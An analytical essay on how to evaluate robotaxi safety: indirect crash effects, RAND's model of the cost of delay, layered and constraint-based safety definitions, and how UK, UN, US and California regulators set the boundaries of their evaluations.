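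To learn whether robotaxis affect crashes among other people, researchers would have to count every crash in a neighbourhood, including those with no robotaxi involved, and compare places where the cars arrived early with similar places where they arrived late. Better reports about robotaxis would not reveal crashes that involve only other people.

Such a study would need to be large. Suppose an area has 1,000 injury crashes a year, involving 1,800 vehicles, and robotaxis come to do 5% of the driving. Over those miles, 90 vehicles would be in crashes at human rates, compared with about 16 at Waymo's rates. If the robotaxis replace human driving and affect nobody else, the area should have about 74 fewer crashes. But the totals for two ordinary years can differ by almost 90 through chance alone. Across ten such areas, researchers would expect about 740 fewer crashes, while chance could shift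 the total by about 280. They could confirm that robotaxis reduce crashes overall, but 200 extra crashes among other people could easily go unnoticed.

Companies could make smaller effects easier to detect by randomly varying how many robotaxis they send to each neighbourhood each week. Researchers could then compare weeks with many robotaxis to weeks with few on the same streets. This would show immediate effects, such as drivers swerving around stopped robotaxis, but not habits that people form over several years.

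Regulators also need to count dangerous events that end without a crash. For motorways, they could ask how many times per million miles a car entered a closed lane, and for its speed and distance from the nearest worker each time. Cameras at the same roadworks could record how often human drivers enter closed lanes, providing the benchmark that the motorway figures lack.

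## Whether a wider evaluation can still produce a decision

Researchers would need years to find out whether robotaxis cause crashes among cars they never touch, but a city may have to decide whether the robotaxis can start running next month. Developers can therefore accept much of what the critics say about people and institutions and still object that an evaluation covering all of it would never end.

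### The practical objection

Every effect of a robotaxi service has further effects. For example, some passengers switch from the bus, the bus company cuts a route, and a café beside the old stop loses customers. So somebody can always ask for another study, and a taxi firm that fears the competition has a good reason to. Deciding to keep the cars out also harms people, but nobody has to write a safety case for that decision.

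A wider evaluation also makes fault harder to assign. When a vehicle hits a mannequin on a test track, engineers know whose job it is to fix the software. If the software, the remote staff, the managers and the regulator's forms all contributed to a crash, each party can blame the others. Evaluators might conclude that everyone was slightly responsible, and nobody would have to change anything.

### The cost of waiting

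Delay is the most serious problem, because more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra, who had worked on RAND's study of test mileage, and David Groves estimated how delay would affect road deaths. They compared releasing automated cars to consumers once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model accounts for how quickly people replace their cars, how quickly automated cars improve and how much they change the amount people drive.

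Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Over about 15 years, releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over the longer term, the result of waiting ranged from about the same number of deaths to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures.

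| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Much of the gap comes from Kalra and Groves's assumption that cars improve mainly by driving more miles, so early release also makes them better sooner. Waymo's record casts some doubt on this. With a few thousand cars and no sales to consumers, the company reached 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which is within the range that RAND called waiting. RAND counted deaths, though, rather than injury crashes. Waymo also began carrying passengers before its cars were nearly perfect and expanded in stages, a policy between the two in the table.

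A bad crash could also slow the whole industry. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations after a single crash. Kalra said that a backlash might halt the industry and cause the most deaths of all, and that the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies.

RAND also acknowledges that nobody has an accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety. This matters most for the 10% threshold. Let D be the number of deaths human drivers would cause over some distance. A fleet that is 10% safer would cause 0.9 × D, and for an even chance of proving the difference at 95% confidence, the gap has to be 1.645 times the typical chance variation:

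0.1 × D = 1.645 × √(0.9 × D), which gives D ≈ 244

If human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet that is 10% safer would have to drive about 22 billion miles to show from deaths that it is safer. That would take more than a century at the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in early 2026. A fleet that is 90% safer has a 74% chance of passing the test in RAND's earlier calculation, which is to drive 275 million miles without a death. A regulator who allows cars on the road when they are 10% safer therefore has to do so before deaths can show that they are safer at all. Injuries could show it after a little over 300 million miles, but the cars would have to be on the road to drive those miles.

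The RAND article discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

Delay can lead to more injury crashes, and developers can now estimate how many from their own record. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, so pausing the whole fleet for a week would lead to about 12 more if every passenger drove instead. With the lower human crash rate from the IIHS study, the pause would lead to about 3 more. But these estimates are for taking the cars off the road, not for studying them. RAND compared two standards for how safe a car must be. A city can count bus passengers while the robotaxis are running, without delaying anything.

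### Dividing the evaluation into layers

One way to keep a wide evaluation manageable is to divide it among people who can each finish their part. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, who all worked at the AI developer Google DeepMind, propose three layers for evaluating AI that produces text, images, audio or video.

The capability layer covers the system and its parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works better for some than for others. The systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For false information, an evaluator would first measure how often a model gets facts wrong, then whether readers believe the errors, and then whether people lose trust in shared sources of news.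 A model could do badly on the first measure but cause little harm if readers check its output.

Different layers can be evaluated at the same time. An economist can study the effects of a comparable older technology while engineers are still training the model. Weidinger and colleagues give AI developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability, and companies that build products from the models the main responsibility for evaluating human interaction. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic effects, because they have specialist knowledge and can follow those effects for years. This arrangement suits developers because it leaves most of the slowest and most expensive work to others, but it is hard to see who else could measure a change in the labour market.

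The researchers also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that went beyond the capability layer. The second layer includes the trial in which members of the public did worse with medical chatbots than the chatbots did alone.

For robotaxis, collision scenarios belong in the first layer, remote assistants and pedestrians in the second, and bus routes in the third. The San Francisco power cut is harder to place. It involved cars requesting help from people, but it became a problem only because hundreds of cars did so at once. Weidinger and colleagues accept that the boundaries between layers are gradual. They also accept that any evaluation will miss some harms, so they want developers to monitor incidents after release, give people who are harmed a quick way to get it put right, and be able to suspend a system.

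The layers do not determine how much evidence is enough in each one. Weidinger and colleagues say that these thresholds need to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups or democratic institutions. Those are better places to debate the thresholds, though the debate would continue there.

### Safety as a set of limits

A city could also evaluate the cars against a list of limits. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that "safer than human drivers on average" is not a sufficient definition of safety. Their most extreme hypothetical is a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

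| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people in vehicles | 800 | 100 |
| Deaths of pedestrians | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

With these illustrative numbers, the technology saves 500 lives, so someone using a model like RAND's would recommend it. It also shifts risk from people who chose to ride onto people who didn't. Koopman and Widen expect some of those affected to reject this trade-off, and think a definition of safety has to allow them to. Waymo's record so far is very different from the table, because its cars have had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark predicts.

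Existing car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. One constraint could require the system to do less harm overall than human drivers. Others could limit the risk to pedestrians or forbid the car to roll through stop signs, even if rolling through them reduced rear-end crashes. Losses can include damage to society, such as a delayed fire engine, and risk includes patterns of losses as well as single events.

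This widens the definition a great deal, but Koopman and Widen say that tracing every hazard in the systems around a car is usually beyond an engineering team's resources, so they propose rules of behaviour instead. One rule might require a car to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates. Another might keep a robotaxi off a street where one has already got stuck. This is their best answer to the practical objection, because engineers can test on a track whether a car follows a rule, even while society argues at length about the reasons for it.

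Someone must still decide which limits to include. If every stakeholder can add one, a single group can block the cars by demanding that they never delay anyone, and two groups can demand opposite things. Limits can also lead to more deaths when they prevent an improvement that would have reduced deaths overall. Koopman and Widen's definition makes such a choice explicit, but a legislature or regulator still has to make it.

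Patterns in incidents are also hard to interpret. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department, or about 15%, happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. They add that it is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. If about 15% of the city's emergency calls also come from there, the cars were no more likely to interfere with a given call there than elsewhere, although its residents still bore more of the interference.

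### What regulators examine

Governments have already had to choose boundaries, and by late 2026 they had chosen different ones.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the worry about fault by settling in advance who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle has a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations. A separately licensed operator must oversee journeys with nobody in charge inside the car. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, can be a crime, which is relevant to what happened at Cruise. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. They can therefore look at everyone involved while legal responsibility stays with an identifiable company.

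The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than RAND's average driver. They must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars. Read literally, this second aim covers crashes that a robotaxi causes without being hit, and crashes caused by added traffic. The Act also requires taxi-like services to have the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Much of this is untested, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

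The United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical requirements. Countries in a 1958 agreement backed them unanimously and will accept vehicles that other members have approved. The United States, China and Canada voted for them under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. The regulation under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave that agreement's parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

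Under the rules, a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the manufacturer's other duties, including audited safety management, credible simulations, a data recorder in each car, and monitoring and reporting after release. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts relied more on these duties and the safety case than on tests with a pass mark. So the regulator examines how a company decides its car is safe, and the release decision still depends on judgement, as it does at Waymo.

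The original rules did not address remote assistance or the signals a car gives to people outside it, where the evidence about people is strongest. The working group that drafted the rules listed both among the omissions in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would suit a power cut like San Francisco's. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

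American federal regulators mostly act after a vehicle is released. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which consist largely of tests for conventional safety features. NHTSA can then investigate and seek a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. Waymo's good average safety record was therefore no defence when its cars passed school buses. In early 2026 the agency asked for public comments on the UN draft, partly to learn how it might relate to future American rules.

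California requires permits before driverless cars can carry the public. Its Department of Motor Vehicles judges the vehicle and the company, and can restrict or suspend a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, asks for a passenger safety plan and collects data on matters such as wheelchair access. San Francisco can object but has no veto. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand there, although city emergency crews had reported at least 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with their work.

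| | The vehicle | The company | Remote staff | Effects on a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once fully in force | Before and after | Before and after | Before and after, through the operator's licence | Partly before, through local consent for taxi-like services |
| United Nations, once in force | Before and after | Before and after, through audits | Not specifically | No |
| United States, federal | Mostly after | Mostly after | After, if an investigation involves them | No |
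| California | Before and after | Before and after | Partly before, mainly the link to the car and training | Partly, mostly through data on passenger services |

All four cover more than the software and still produce decisions, which is good evidence that a wider evaluation can end. None covers anything close to all effects on all parties. The last column is the emptiest, so a city that wants to know how robotaxis affect its buses will mostly have to study that itself.

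### Deployment as a public experiment

Jack Stilgoe thinks regulators should stop expecting to know the effects of self-driving cars in advance. In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), he borrows the sociologist Brian Wynne's description of technology as a large experiment conducted in real time. If the public is part of an experiment, it should at least learn from the results and have some say in the experiment's purpose.

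Stilgoe's main example is Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in 2016 when his Tesla, traveling at 74 miles an hour on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the road. The highway patrol blamed the truck driver, and NHTSA found that Brown was at fault too. The NTSB investigated further and learned that Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 of the 37 and a half minutes he spent on Autopilot. It could tell that the car had failed to detect the truck, but it didn't have enough data to explain why.

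He therefore wants rules that compel companies to share crash data, so that investigators don't depend on companies' goodwill and developers can learn from each other's mistakes. He also supports a proposal by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London for an agency, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would test new systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Deciding whether a car is safe enough would also require asking what it is for, which he considers a democratic question.

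Tesla had already answered similar critics. Elon Musk told a journalist to "do the bloody math", claiming that universal use of Autopilot would have prevented about half of the world's more than one million annual road deaths. When *Consumer Reports* called for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla replied that it based its decisions on real-world data. Stilgoe objects that such calculations leave out who benefits and who bears the risk, and that people reasonably expect more of complex systems they have to trust. People still take plane crashes seriously, for example, even though flying is safer than driving. Musk's calculation was also unreliable because nobody knew Autopilot's true crash rate.

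Waymo can make the same reply with much better data. It can also object that medicine-style approval would slow repairs. A drug stays the same for years, but Waymo installed its school-bus fix across the fleet in less than two weeks. If an agency had to approve each version, the faulty one might have stayed on the road longer. The UN approach avoids some of this delay by auditing how the company makes and checks its changes. It also adopts part of what Stilgoe asked for by requiring a data recorder and reports after release, though neither requirement gives residents a say in what the experiment is for.

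### Choosing a boundary for a decision

An evaluation can end if the evaluator starts with the decision to be made, lists the options, and includes an effect only if some plausible finding about it would change the choice. For example, crashes that robotaxis cause among other cars without touching them are worth studying, but they would have to be implausibly common to outweigh the injuries that robotaxis now prevent. A regulator can therefore decide now whether robotaxis reduce injuries and study those crashes later.

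| Decision | What the evaluation needs to cover | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ship a software update | Driving scenarios, and whether cars will ask remote staff more questions | Effects on buses |
| Open a service in a new city | The record elsewhere, local hazards, emergency crews, staffing for a power cut | How residents' habits change over years |
| Keep running after finding a fault | How often the fault occurs, how badly it could hurt someone, what a pause would cost | The fleet's effect on congestion |
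| Allow several thousand more cars | Traffic, bus income, access for disabled people, who gains and who loses | Most details of the software |

The Austin school bus case shows how narrow the third kind of evaluation can be. The district wanted Waymo off its streets only while children were getting on and off buses. Assume that Waymo drove 40,000 miles a week there at those times (an invented figure) and that its passengers would drive themselves during a pause. By the company's own comparison with human drivers, the pause would then cause one extra serious injury about every two and a half years. Without the pause, the cars would illegally pass about 145 buses in that period if violations continued at the rate reported that November after the update, when there were five. The pause would prevent more serious injuries than it caused if more than one in 145 illegal passes seriously injured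 a child. Nobody knows how often that happens, but it is the right question for Waymo and the district to have argued about, and they could have done so without a theory of urban transport.

Whoever writes the list of options has a lot of influence over the answer. A company asked how to improve its service is unlikely to list more buses as an alternative, and Crawford and Calo made this complaint about focus groups. A regulator can limit this influence by publishing the options before the evaluation begins and letting the people affected propose others until a set date.

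How easily a decision can be reversed also matters. A regulator can suspend a robotaxi service in a day, so it can reasonably learn some things by watching the cars run, if it has the data and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. A bus route is much harder to bring back once the operator has sold the buses and the passengers have bought cars or moved. Before robotaxis arrive, a city that might lose a bus route should count the route's passengers and decide how large a fall in ridership would lead it to limit the robotaxi fleet or pay to keep the route.
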